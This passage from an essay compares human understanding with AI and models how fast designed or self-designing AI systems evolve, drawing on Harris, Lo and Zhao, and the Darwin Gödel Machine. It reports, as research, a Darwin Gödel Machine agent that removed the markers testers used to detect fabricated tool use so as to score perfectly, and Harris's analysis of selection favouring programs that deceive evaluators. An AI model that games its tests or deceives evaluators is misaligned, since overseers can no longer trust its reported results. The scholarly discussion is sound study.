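Intuition can also improve with practice. Boudry and colleagues describe how beginners have to trust the mathematics, while experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why. Physicists borrow familiar images, such as waves, and replace them when they fail. They can also express the same theory in mathematical forms that make the same predictions but suggest different images. These images can build on one another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, an idea that had itself once seemed bizarre. Newton had made the solar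 system easier to grasp by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop so fast that it circled the Earth.

Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* uses the same theory as evidence for Rees, because most humans, and even most physicists, can't really understand it. The two sides mean different things by understanding. Physicists have representational access to the quantum world, but few if any have complete imaginative understanding of it. Deutsch wants something different from both, an explanation of what is happening and why, which accurate predictions alone don't provide. A machine might similarly supply a theory that predicts everything correctly but leaves people wondering what it means.

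### Whether mental aids can combine without limit

Boudry and his colleagues give two reasons for expecting scaffolding to keep extending what humans can understand. People can combine existing aids in new ways. Twenty aids give more than a million possible combinations, and each new aid doubles the number. People can also use one aid to make the next, as they used mathematics to design computers and now use computers to do mathematics.

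They also imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that human brains, which evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. The visitors would have been wrong, which is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about what people will never understand.

Human aids might lead to endless new discoveries and still miss whole areas of reality, just as a bishop on an endless chessboard can visit infinitely many squares but never leave the colour it started on. The history of science can't settle whether human understanding has a limit, because it records only what people managed to understand. If some ideas were permanently out of reach, the record would look much the same.

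Boudry and his colleagues want pessimists to show that no combination of aids, including those not yet invented, could solve a supposed mystery. Nobody could meet that standard. It is fair to demand this of McGinn, who says that humans will never explain consciousness, but not of Rees, who only suspects that there is a limit somewhere. Deutsch's claim that there is no limit is as sweeping as McGinn's and needs as much support. Boudry and his colleagues are more careful than Deutsch, since they accept that people may never fully represent some areas of reality and conclude only that it is too early to be pessimistic.

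### Questions that never occur to anyone

Dennett objects that a monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't even ask about them. This suggests that humans are in a better position with any question they can ask. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor believe in permanent limits to human understanding, but they also say that people can parse, and so presumably understand, an infinite number of sentences. Dennett also asks why, if that is so, people couldn't understand the sentences that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness.

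But people can recognise a sentence as grammatical without understanding it. Most English speakers can parse "every compact manifold admits a triangulation" without knowing what it means, let alone that it is false. They could learn, because mathematicians can explain the terms using simpler ones. Dennett's argument therefore works only if people can build every concept they will ever need from concepts they already have, which is the point in dispute.

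Dennett asked McGinn for a question that a creature can understand but whose answer it can't, and an example from logic comes close. It is the statement "This statement has no proof in system S shorter than a trillion trillion symbols", where S is a standard set of axioms for arithmetic that proves only truths. A shorter proof would make the statement false, and S proves nothing false, so the statement must be true. S can prove it by checking every shorter string of symbols, but nobody could read such a proof. Yet we can explain in one sentence why the statement is true, by reasoning about S from outside. This example favours Deutsch and Dennett, since a change of viewpoint replaces an impossibly long proof with a short explanation, but it doesn't show that such a viewpoint always exists.

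Some questions may never occur to humans, as Wolpert fears, and Dennett's objection doesn't rule this out. One answer is that new knowledge keeps leading people to questions they could not have asked before. Deutsch told Walker that in 1900, nobody who was asked how to generate more electricity would have thought of the properties of the uranium atom. Within a few decades, physicists were asking detailed questions about those properties. A question that no one can ask today may become obvious later, though this doesn't show that every such question will.

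### When the aid is an AI

Pencils and calculators help people follow their own reasoning, whereas an AI can do the reasoning for them. Suppose an AI reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying, without knowing how the AI found the factors. If the AI explains that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and that a² − b² always equals (a − b) × (a + b), a person can learn the method. She can then factor 9,991 herself by noticing that it is 100² − 3², which equals 97 × 103. Handling a new case without the AI is good evidence that she has understood the explanation. If she can only repeat it, she is trusting the AI, even if the explanation sounded clear.

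*Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that "fluency is not transparency", since a well-written argument may be persuasive without being valid. People who rely on AI to extend their understanding may also eventually lose the skill to notice when a proof is incomplete.

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) goes further and argues that people may end up able to check that a much more powerful system succeeds but never able to know why, which it calls "Check-but-never-Know". The argument assumes that the system's strategy is irreducible, meaning that the shortest way to describe it is to go through it step by step. But an irreducible strategy has no simple explanation, so the machine couldn't know one either. The paper also concludes that a fixed observer will understand less as machines predict more accurately. Boudry and his colleagues would reply that human observers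 aren't fixed, because they keep acquiring new aids.

Scientists already rely on trust. A physicist who works on the Higgs boson relies on colleagues for most of the evidence, and we still say that physicists understand it. But each part of that evidence makes sense to some human being. If only an AI understood a crucial part, we could say that humans plus their aids understood the whole only by counting the AI's understanding as ours. Human understanding could then never fall behind that of machines, but only by definition. The more interesting claim is that people could learn from the AI and then do without it.

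### What each side would accept as a counterexample

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) turns Deutsch's view into an explicit conjecture. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. Its weak form is that they can understand most of it. The paper offers no argument for either form and leaves the class for others to define. A counterexample to the strong form would be an "alien concept", one that a machine relies on but nobody can translate into human terms, even with good explanations and plenty of effort.

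*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests how to look for candidates inside language models. Researchers would need to find an internal pattern reliably in many contexts and show that changing it changes the model's behaviour, while their attempts to describe it in human terms remained vague or inconsistent. They could then locate and manipulate the pattern without knowing what it meant.

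The paper also includes a counting argument. Ten on/off switches can be set in 1,024 combinations, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to sort those combinations into two groups. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows only about 10¹⁴⁸ descriptions a hundred symbols long, so nearly all the groupings have no description that short. But nearly all of them are also arbitrary lists, useless to any model. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the counting alone does not show that models use distinctions humans can't express, and treat whether they do as a question for experiments.

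Even a pattern that passed their tests wouldn't refute Deutsch, because people might not have invented the right concept yet. In a better test, one AI would teach the concept to another, and people would get the same lessons and any tools they liked, except an AI that did the thinking for them. If the second AI then used the concept correctly in new situations while people kept failing for decades, Deutsch could still say that they needed more time or better hardware, but his claim would mean less each time he said so. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* quotes him as saying that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", so he could also say that the concept wasn't worth understanding. To rule that out, he would have to accept in advance that it was.

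McGinn would be wrong if people came to understand an explanation of how the brain produces consciousness. Rees's hunch is harder to refute, because people could understand any single discovery and still face a limit somewhere else. A proof that all possible minds, including human ones, can understand one another would refute it. Without such a proof, the best evidence against it would be a long series of machine discoveries that seemed incomprehensible at first but that people later learned to explain and extend without the machines' help.

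## How much faster design is than selection

How well people can keep up with designed minds depends partly on how fast those minds change. In a New Scientist comment piece, Rees wrote that secular intelligent design would proceed "perhaps thousands of times faster than Darwinian selection" (quoted in *Deep space exploration could lead to emergence of new genetically modified humans*). *How humans may populate the universe in the billions of years ahead* (Rees, 2022) gives the same figure, hedged with "potentially", but includes no calculation to support it.

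Farmer and Belin also expected a great acceleration. Lo and Zhao have now built a model in which one can calculate it, though in generations rather than years.

### A population in a changed environment

In Lo and Zhao's model, each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which will succeed. For example, the individuals could be birds that nest once in their lives, either in a valley or on a hillside. Only valley nests succeed in a dry year, which has probability *p*, and only hillside nests succeed in a wet year, because the valley floods. All the birds in a generation nest in the same year and face the same weather, and each successful nest produces *m* young. Each lineage inherits a behaviour *f*, the share of its birds that nest in the valley.

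Suppose that *p* is 0.8 and *m* is 2. A lineage that splits evenly between valley and hillside loses half its nests every year and doubles the rest, so it stays the same size. A lineage with *f* = 0.8 multiplies by 1.6 in a dry year and by 0.4 in a wet one. Over five years, four of them dry, it grows by a factor of 1.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 2.6. Birds that always nested in the valley would grow faster until the first wet year, which would wipe them out. Lo and Zhao prove that the best behaviour is always to match the odds, so that *f* = *p*.

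They call the growth that a lineage loses by doing anything else its growth regret:

regret = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

For the evenly split lineage, the regret is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.193 per generation. This formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Near the best behaviour, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error removes about three quarters of the regret.

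Now suppose that wet and dry years used to be equally common, but the climate has become drier. Nearly all the birds still split evenly, but a few already nest in the valley 80% of the time. In Lo and Zhao's Darwinian mechanism, no lineage can change its behaviour, so the population adapts only as the adapted birds multiply. Their ratio to the other birds rises by 60% in a dry year and falls by 60% in a wet one. Over many years, the ratio grows by an average of about 21% per generation (e^0.193 is about 1.21).

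If the adapted lineage starts as one bird in a million, it needs about ln(1,000,000)/0.193, or 72, generations on average to reach half the population. With human generations of 25 years, that would take some 1,800 years. If it starts as one in a trillion, a million times rarer, it needs about 143 generations, only twice as many, because the wait grows with the logarithm of the starting rarity (Theorem 1 in the paper). But if no bird has the right behaviour at the start, the population never adapts, because Lo and Zhao leave out mutation.

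### What learning and search add

In the Lamarckian mechanism, the birds with the old behaviour learn and pass on what they have learned. Each generation closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its inherited behaviour and the best one, 10% in Lo and Zhao's main illustration. Starting from 0.5, the share of birds nesting in the valley would rise to 0.53, then 0.557, and reach about 0.66 after seven generations, or 175 years at 25 years per generation. The Darwinian population takes 72 generations to become half adapted, which gives it an average behaviour of 0.65.

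Theorem 2 shows that learning also removes the disadvantage the best behaviour has when it is rare. The population reaches it even if nobody had it at the start.

Agent-directed evolution adds search to learning. Each generation produces one or more variants of its behaviour, and each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to some maximum. An evaluator picks the best variant, and learning then proceeds as before. With a single variant and a maximum of 50%, the birds would usually close half the gap within two generations. Theorem 3 shows that the gain from search adds to the gain from learning.

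Theorem 4 shows that agent-directed evolution is fastest in the long run, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution, provided that learning closes more than 1 − e^(−regret) of the gap per generation. In the example, that threshold is about 17.5%, so birds that learn at 10% miss it. The shortfall makes little difference, because the theorem concerns how fast the last traces of regret disappear. Selection would catch up with the 10% learners only after about 160 generations, when the learners had closed all but a ten-millionth of the gap.

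Adding very slow learning to selection can make adaptation take longer than selection alone. Lo and Zhao simulated a change in *p* from 0.4 to 0.6, with one individual in 10,000 already adapted. Natural selection alone needed about 145 generations to remove 99% of the regret. Lamarckian evolution needed 22 generations with 10% learning but 223 with 1% learning. Slow learning can delay adaptation because, as the maladapted lineage improves, the adapted one loses its advantage and stops spreading.

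Agent-directed evolution with one variant per generation took 6.2 generations, about 23 times as fast as selection. Even that figure overstates design's advantage, because every attempt in the model moves in the right direction and the evaluator already knows which behaviour is best. Real birds or engineers would first have to find out how often dry years come. If they could learn only from the weather, they would get one observation per generation and need roughly ten to distinguish a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.5 with any confidence. They could learn much faster from a good climate simulation, but someone would have to build it first.

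### Where search stops helping

On hard problems, trying more variants per generation soon brings little extra benefit. If the best attempt can close only half the gap, five variants per generation cut the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, twenty cut it to about 3.7, and no number of variants could cut it below three.

If an attempt can close the whole gap, the total gain has no ceiling, but each additional variant adds less. With *n* variants, the gain is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, so 10,000 variants give only about 9.8 times the gain of one. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once in September 2026 to find a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Lo and Zhao interpret this as a choice to use more computing power to get a result sooner.

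An agent that wants to save resources would search less, especially on hard problems. Suppose each variant takes 5% as many resources as a generation of learning. The agent would use the fewest resources by trying nine variants if one attempt can close the whole gap, five if it can close at most half, and three if it can close at most a fifth. If an attempt can close no more than 0.5% of the gap, the agent would use the fewest resources by not searching at all.

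Search does more harm than good when the evaluator has the wrong target. If the evaluator believes that 30% of years are dry when the true figure is 80%, the birds will move from 0.5 towards 0.3. Their regret falls from 0.082 to zero by the evaluator's measure, but their true regret rises from 0.193 to 0.534, so they would have done better not to adapt. Theorem 5 shows that more variants would only bring them to 0.3 sooner.

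Natural selection can eventually repair the damage, because it depends on which nests succeed, not on what the evaluator believes. The repair is slowest when the mistake is small. If the evaluator's target is 0.7, birds with the correct behaviour gain an advantage of only about 0.026 per generation. Starting from one in a million, they would need more than 500 generations to make up half the population, or about 13,000 years if each generation took as long as a human one.

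Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. One descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers that testers used to detect when an agent had made up its use of a tool, but it did not fix the underlying fault.

### Measured rates of change

Biologists often express rates of evolution in darwins, a unit that J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1949. One darwin is a change in a trait by a factor of e, about 2.7, over a million years. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compiled more than 500 rates in *Rates of Evolution* (1983). Fossil lineages averaged less than 0.1 darwins, while animals in selection experiments averaged about 58,700.

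The rates differ by a factor of more than half a million, even though nobody in those experiments redesigned a genome. This is partly because experimenters select very strongly. The rest of the difference comes from the length of time over which the rates are measured. If a beak grows by 5% in one decade and shrinks back in the next, its rate of change is high over ten years and zero over twenty. Fossils record the net change over thousands or millions of years, so reversals and periods of little change lower the measured rate.

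In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), the archaeologist Charles Perreault compared how fast human technologies and animal bodies change. Both appear to change faster when measured over shorter periods. After allowing for that, he still found that technologies changed faster, even when he took the animals' generation times into account. However, *The pace of modern culture* (2020), by Lambert and colleagues, found that pop songs, novels, medical papers and cars changed at rates comparable to those of many animal populations. Engineers design every part of a car and can redesign it, but buyers, regulations and existing factories discourage them from doing so quickly.

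Nobody has measured AI's rate of change in darwins, and the best-known figures are for its price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years. The full report behind the article, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), estimates that the cost has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

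Individual cases vary a great deal. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower average of 5-fold to 10-fold a year and cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

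These figures measure how cheaply a machine can do something machines could already do. If a company ran the same model on cheaper chips and passed on the savings, the price would fall even though no mind had changed. Biology has no obvious equivalent, except perhaps how much less food an animal needs to solve the same problem than its ancestors did.

The share of research tasks that AI agents can finish without help would come closer to measuring a change in ability. Suppose a company's agents completed 20% of the tasks that researchers gave them in spring and 40% in autumn. The share would have doubled in half a year, but it could double only once more because it can't exceed 100%. It would also depend on which tasks the researchers chose, and they might give the agents harder ones as the agents improved. The share therefore wouldn't measure the speed of evolution either, though it would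 be evidence about whether machines could soon design their successors.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI said that AI could not yet automate AI research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the group tried six models on its own staff's work the following month, and none met its standard for employees.

### Human generations and machine generations

None of these rates can be compared directly with Lo and Zhao's results, but the generations in those results can be converted into years. The table shows the conversion for their simulation, in which a population removes 99% of its regret.

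| Mechanism | Generations | At 25 years each | At three months each | At one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 3,625 years | 36 years | 6 days |
| Lamarckian, 10% learning | 22 | 550 years | 5.5 years | 22 hours |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 | 155 years | 19 months | 6 hours |

Generation length matters much more than whether change comes from design or selection. Blind selection with a new generation every hour would finish in less than a week, while humans who redesigned their children with great skill would need 150 years.

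People who wanted to redesign themselves genetically would face this delay however good their science became. Rees says they would first need to work out which combinations of genes produce a desired quality, and then be able to synthesise a genome that has them. He reports that optimists think designer babies may be conceivable by the end of the century. He also warns that changing something as complicated as the genome may have unforeseen harmful effects.

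Those effects could take a lifetime to appear. If scientists edited an embryo to improve its reasoning as an adult, they would wait about twenty years to find out whether the edit had worked and perhaps seventy to learn whether it caused dementia. Even if they were allowed to test many edits at once in different children, each trial would take just as long. They could shorten the wait only by predicting the effects better, which would require a much deeper understanding of how genes affect brain development. Brain implants would avoid some of this delay, since an adult could replace one every few years.

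Machines do not have to grow up, but developing a new one still takes time. Suppose a laboratory spends one month designing a model and three months training and testing it. If AI made the design work a hundred times faster, the cycle would shrink from four months to just over three, making development about a third faster. To go much faster, the laboratory would also have to speed up training and testing.

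Developing AI models takes chips, and factories cannot make enough of them. Epoch AI reports that computing capacity for AI grew 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how quickly chips communicate, grew 4.6-fold. If each new generation of models needed ten times as much computing as the last, the world's capacity, growing 2.6-fold a year, would take about 2.4 years to catch up. Laboratories can avoid this delay for a while by devoting a larger share of their chips to one model or finding more efficient methods. New chips also need electricity, and power stations and transmission lines can take years to build.

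Physical experiments are even harder to speed up. A factory has to make each new chip design, and robots have to be tested in real time. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of research will advance proportionally less by 2030 than the digital parts, though it adds that this will give people strong reasons to remove the bottlenecks. Software that designs software could avoid most of these delays, at least until it needed a larger computer.

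### Testing "thousands of times faster"

Rees's figure comes from a passage about settlers on Mars who modify their children, so it is fairest to start with biological design. Redesigning children takes at least one generation. If natural selection would need 72 generations to make the same change, as in the bird example, design can be at most 72 times as fast. It can be thousands of times faster only when selection would need thousands of generations.

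Producing a new species may well be such a case. In his essay on deep time, Rees calls a million years, or 40,000 human generations, the typical timescale of Darwinian selection. He expects the settlers' descendants to become a new species "within a few centuries", and 300 years is 12 generations. A million years is about 3,300 times as long, so "thousands of times faster" follows from his two estimates.

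The claim is therefore only as reliable as those estimates, and the second is a guess about people who do not yet exist and techniques that nobody has mastered. Rees acknowledged the uncertainty in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), where he wrote that experts dispute how fast humans could change.

The million years is also a doubtful measure of how fast selection can work, because it includes long periods when species were under no pressure to change. Breeders produced most modern dog breeds within about two centuries by choosing which dogs had puppies. All those dogs still belong to one species, and the breeders drew on differences that had built up over thousands of years, but the new breeds show how much consistent selection can do in a hundred generations or so. Genetic redesign might be a few times faster than that kind of selection, or a few dozen.

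Machines could reach Rees's figure more easily. He told Webb (2022), in *Life, the universe and everything*, that electronic entities might take over from human civilisation in less than 1,000 years. In the table, agent-directed machines with a new generation every three months adapt about 2,300 times as fast as humans under natural selection. A new generation every hour would make them about five million times as fast, although the shortage of chips would prevent anyone from rebuilding a large system that often.

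Design accounts for only a small part of either number. Of the 2,300-fold difference, a factor of 23 comes from learning and search, and a factor of 100 comes from replacing 25-year generations with three-month ones. Machines that merely copied themselves, without foresight, would also gain the factor of 100.

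## Whether selection still shapes systems that design their successors

Lo and Zhao's model assumes that every attempt at a better design moves in the right direction. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), drops that assumption and allows a program to design successors that are better than itself, worse, or nothing like it.

Harris represents all possible programs as an infinite tree. The starting program is the root, and each branch leads to a successor that a program might design. Branches never rejoin, so no design recurs. The number of different programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, which leaves plenty of room for new designs. Nearly all of these programs would crash or do nothing, but Harris expects that a great many could design successors.

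People can choose how much computing power to give a program's successors, and Harris defines that amount as the program's fitness. But the program's code determines what it designs, so people can't choose that. It is as if a breeder decided which dogs had puppies, but each dog designed its own puppies.

### Why fitness need not rise

In 1930, Ronald Fisher proved what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the version Harris uses, the mean fitness of a population without mutation rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. Variance is never negative, so mean fitness never falls.

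Suppose half the programs in a population have fitness 1, half have fitness 3, and all of them make exact copies of themselves. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the theorem predicts that the mean will rise by 0.5. Counting the copies gives the same answer. The fitter programs leave three times as many copies as the others, so they make up three quarters of the next generation, and the new mean is 2.5.

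Fisher's theorem is a special case of the Price equation, named after George Price, which covers any trait *z*:

change in mean *z* = Cov(*f*/*F*, *z*) + E(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *f* is a program's fitness, *F* is the mean fitness, and *z*′ is the average value of the trait among the program's successors. The covariance term, which Harris calls the selection term, is positive if fitter programs tend to have more of the trait. E is an average over parents, weighted by their number of successors, and the mutation term it appears in measures how much successors differ from their parents in the trait. If the trait is fitness itself and all copies are exact, the mutation term is zero and the selection term equals the variance in fitness divided by the mean, as in Fisher's theorem.

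Now suppose that the programs with fitness 3 are poor designers and all their successors have fitness 1. The selection term is still +½, but the mutation term is ¾ × (1 − 3), or −1½, so mean fitness falls from 2 to 1. Fisher's theorem no longer applies in Harris's model. The Price equation still holds because it is only a way of accounting for change, but nobody can use it to predict fitness without knowing what the programs will design.

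Mutation matters in biology too, but most mutations are small and roughly reversible, so a population can settle into a balance between mutation and selection. Even then, the type that leaves the most offspring may lose to one that tolerates mutation better. If a virus leaves three offspring and mutations ruin 60% of them, it has 1.2 undamaged offspring on average. A hardier virus that leaves two offspring and loses only 10% has 1.8. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. Self-designing programs can change far more in one generation, and because they never return to an earlier design, they cannot settle into such a balance.

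Their fitness could even fall forever. If every program designed only one successor, half as fit as itself, selection could not reverse the decline, because people would have no alternatives to choose from. Harris notes that this seems odd behaviour for a capable program, but that a temporary loss of fitness may be a necessary step towards a much better design.

### Success through descendants

Because present fitness is a poor guide, Harris measures a program's success by what happens to its descendants. Suppose lines A and B each begin with one copy. Line A has fitness 3 in the first generation and 1 in every later generation, while line B has fitness 1 in the first generation and 2 in every later generation.

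| Generations | Copies of A | Copies of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 |

Line B overtakes line A in the third generation and makes up more than 99% of the population after ten generations, even though A was fitter at the start.

Harris's lineage exponent is the average factor by which a line multiplies per generation in the long run. It is the limit of the *n*th root of the line's size after *n* generations. For A, this root is 1.44 after three generations and 1.12 after ten, and it approaches 1. For B, it is 1.59 and then 1.87, and it approaches 2. When a line branches, its size depends on the mean fitness of all its members in each generation, so the exponent is the geometric mean of those means. Some lines have no exponent because the average never settles, which can happen if fitness alternates between 1 and 2 for longer and longer stretches.

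A successor's exponent can be lower than its parent's but never higher, because the parent's line includes all the successor's descendants. A line whose exponent is lower than that of the whole population eventually shrinks to a negligible share of it, even if the line grows for many generations.

### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris proves that mean fitness will approach the highest level that programs in the tree can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy is as fit as the original but only ever copies itself.

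Suppose the upper limit is 2 and η is 10%. Locked programs with fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 per generation. Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs with fitness above 1.9 lose at least a tenth of their successors to the locked group, so they leave at most 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, outside it. The locked programs above 1.9 therefore take over, and the same reasoning works if 1.9 is replaced by 1.99 or any other number just below 2.

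A weaker condition, that every program has at least a 10% chance of designing a successor as fit as itself, would not prevent mean fitness from fluctuating forever. It guarantees only that the population's long-run growth factor is at least 10% of the maximum, or 0.2 in this example.

Locking preserves good designs, and nearly the whole population ends up consisting of programs that no longer design anything new. In Harris's model, plain copying secures the gains of design, whereas Sutton expects an age in which copying without understanding ends. A laboratory could preserve good designs in a similar way by keeping its old models and running them again whenever the new ones are disappointing.

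If fitness has no upper limit, locking is less effective. Each new fittest system may be so much fitter than its predecessors that its successors vastly outnumber all the earlier locked copies. If most of those successors are failures, the share of the population with zero fitness could repeatedly reach nearly 90%.

High fitness also doesn't guarantee safety. If only one program in a million were dangerous, a company that ran ten million programs would still be running about ten dangerous ones. Harris argues mathematically that when a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome can be disastrous even if almost every program has reached maximum fitness.

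### Selection for deceiving evaluators

Harris also considers what happens when people give computing power to programs that impress them. He supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving evaluators, and that the two evolve independently. If the locking condition holds and fitness has an upper limit, both rise to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute at most 2 and deception at most 1, a program needs the maximum of both to reach the highest possible fitness of 3.

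Selection of this kind could work quickly. If honest programs had fitness 2 and equally capable deceptive ones had fitness 3, the ratio of deceptive to honest programs would grow by half each generation. Starting from one in a thousand, deceptive programs would make up half the population after about 17 generations.

The result depends on deception carrying no fitness penalty. If evaluators caught a deceptive program with probability *p* in each generation and assigned it a fitness of zero, its average fitness would be 3 × (1 − *p*). Selection would then favor deception only if evaluators caught fewer than a third of the deceivers. Harris's model does not specify how many they would catch.

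Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgement, since a program can't charm an automatic test. He accepts that programs might still find ways to score well without doing what the test's designers wanted. Such cases are common in digital evolution, where programs or simulated creatures evolve inside a computer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many of them. In one, researchers wanted virtual creatures to jump but got creatures that somersaulted without jumping. Objective tests would therefore remove one reason for programs to deceive people, but people would still need to check what the programs do.

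The model's programs cannot communicate, form coalitions, borrow code from other lineages or change their designs in response to what people do. The theorems may therefore not apply to a market in which every company copies its rivals' best ideas.

### An experiment with simulated markets

Much of the dispute between Hendrycks, Boudry and *Evolvable AI* is about whether competition can produce traits that nobody wants. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with populations of 20 AI agents. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

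In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token, or short piece of text, they wrote.

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. Its replacement received a reworded prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The language model that reworded the prompt was told to vary it, but not what the market rewarded. The agents didn't know the payment rules either, had no memory and got no feedback on their results, so none of them could plan to beat the market.

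Both markets were harsh at first. In one, fines quickly put some agents into debt, because an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even and the average agent was right only 37% of the time. In the other, an agent that wrote 310 tokens lost 210 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth round.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. In the market that rewarded accuracy, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% on average. In the market that charged for tokens, token use fell from 309 per answer to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Typical phrases in the surviving prompts included "Double-check your calculations" in the accuracy market, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" in the token market. Language models do long sums better when they write out the steps, so charging for tokens also removed most of the correct answers, although the market was not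 designed to reward mistakes.

But the rewording itself might have caused some of the change. A model that repeatedly rewrites a prompt might tend to add advice about working carefully, whatever the market pays for. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore included a neutral condition with no money or bankruptcies. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen agents. Prompts still varied and passed to later agents, but no prompt had an advantage.

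Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but it was half as large as the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. Selection probably accounts for the difference between 67% and the accuracy market's 94%, and rewording may account for much of the rest. The token market provides stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy collapsed there even though any effect of rewording would have raised it. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

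The experiment shows that selection can change AI agents in unwanted ways without any agent intending it. It cannot show how often this happens in real markets, where few customers would go on paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten. The agents did not trade or communicate, and the experiment used one model and one kind of task. Most importantly, Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately excluded foresight. A real company would notice that its agents had stopped showing their working, find out why and rewrite the prompt. The result is more relevant to work that customers rarely check, such as summaries of long documents that nobody else will read. A company that cut its costs on such work might lose accuracy for years before anyone complained.

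### Breeding by benchmark

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds the foresight that the simulated markets lacked. It started with one coding agent, whose underlying language model never changed. In each of 80 rounds, an agent read the records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code. The new agent then took a set of programming tests. Agents were more likely to be chosen as parents if they scored well, and less likely if they already had many working offspring.

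The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, while the original solved 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Agents invented better tools for editing files and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

The history of the best SWE-bench agent fits Harris's argument about descendants. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their own parents. They could still have offspring because the system kept every agent that could edit code and gave each some chance of reproducing. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, a bad change held back all later versions.

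In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent's test results predict the best score among its descendants. The performance measures that the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system use to choose parents had correlations of between 0.27 and 0.44 with descendants' success, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. An estimate that pooled results from an agent's whole line correlated much better, at 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other. When Wang and colleagues chose parents this way, they found a slightly better SWE-bench agent in less than half the computing time. Their measure resembles the lineage exponent, but covers a few dozen generations at most instead of an unlimited number.

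In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could not change it. Boudry classes the system as domesticated evolution because success on tests that people chose largely determines which agents reproduce. That seems right, although people have since handed more of the process to agents. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the procedure by which they design successors. The agents gave themselves lasting memory and ways to track their performance. Procedures they had developed for reviewing research papers and training robots also helped them produce better graders of olympiad mathematics.

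People still set the tests in that system and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. In preliminary trials, Zhang and colleagues let the system try to improve that rule. Control of the tests matters more, because if agents could also write the tests that decided which of them reproduced, people would no longer set the criteria, and the comparison with breeders would fail even if every agent still ran on a laboratory's computers.

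### Evolution without a goal in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra at the University of Delaware as a digital world in which nobody set the programs any tests. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 simple instructions. Ray placed in it an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Its descendants competed for memory and processing time, and occasional random errors altered their code.

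Programs that copied themselves faster became more common. According to the university's magazine, Messenger, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Others evolved into parasites, which used their neighbours' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. Some hosts became immune, and newly evolved hyper-parasites took processing time from the parasites. Later programs could reproduce only in groups, which cheats then invaded.

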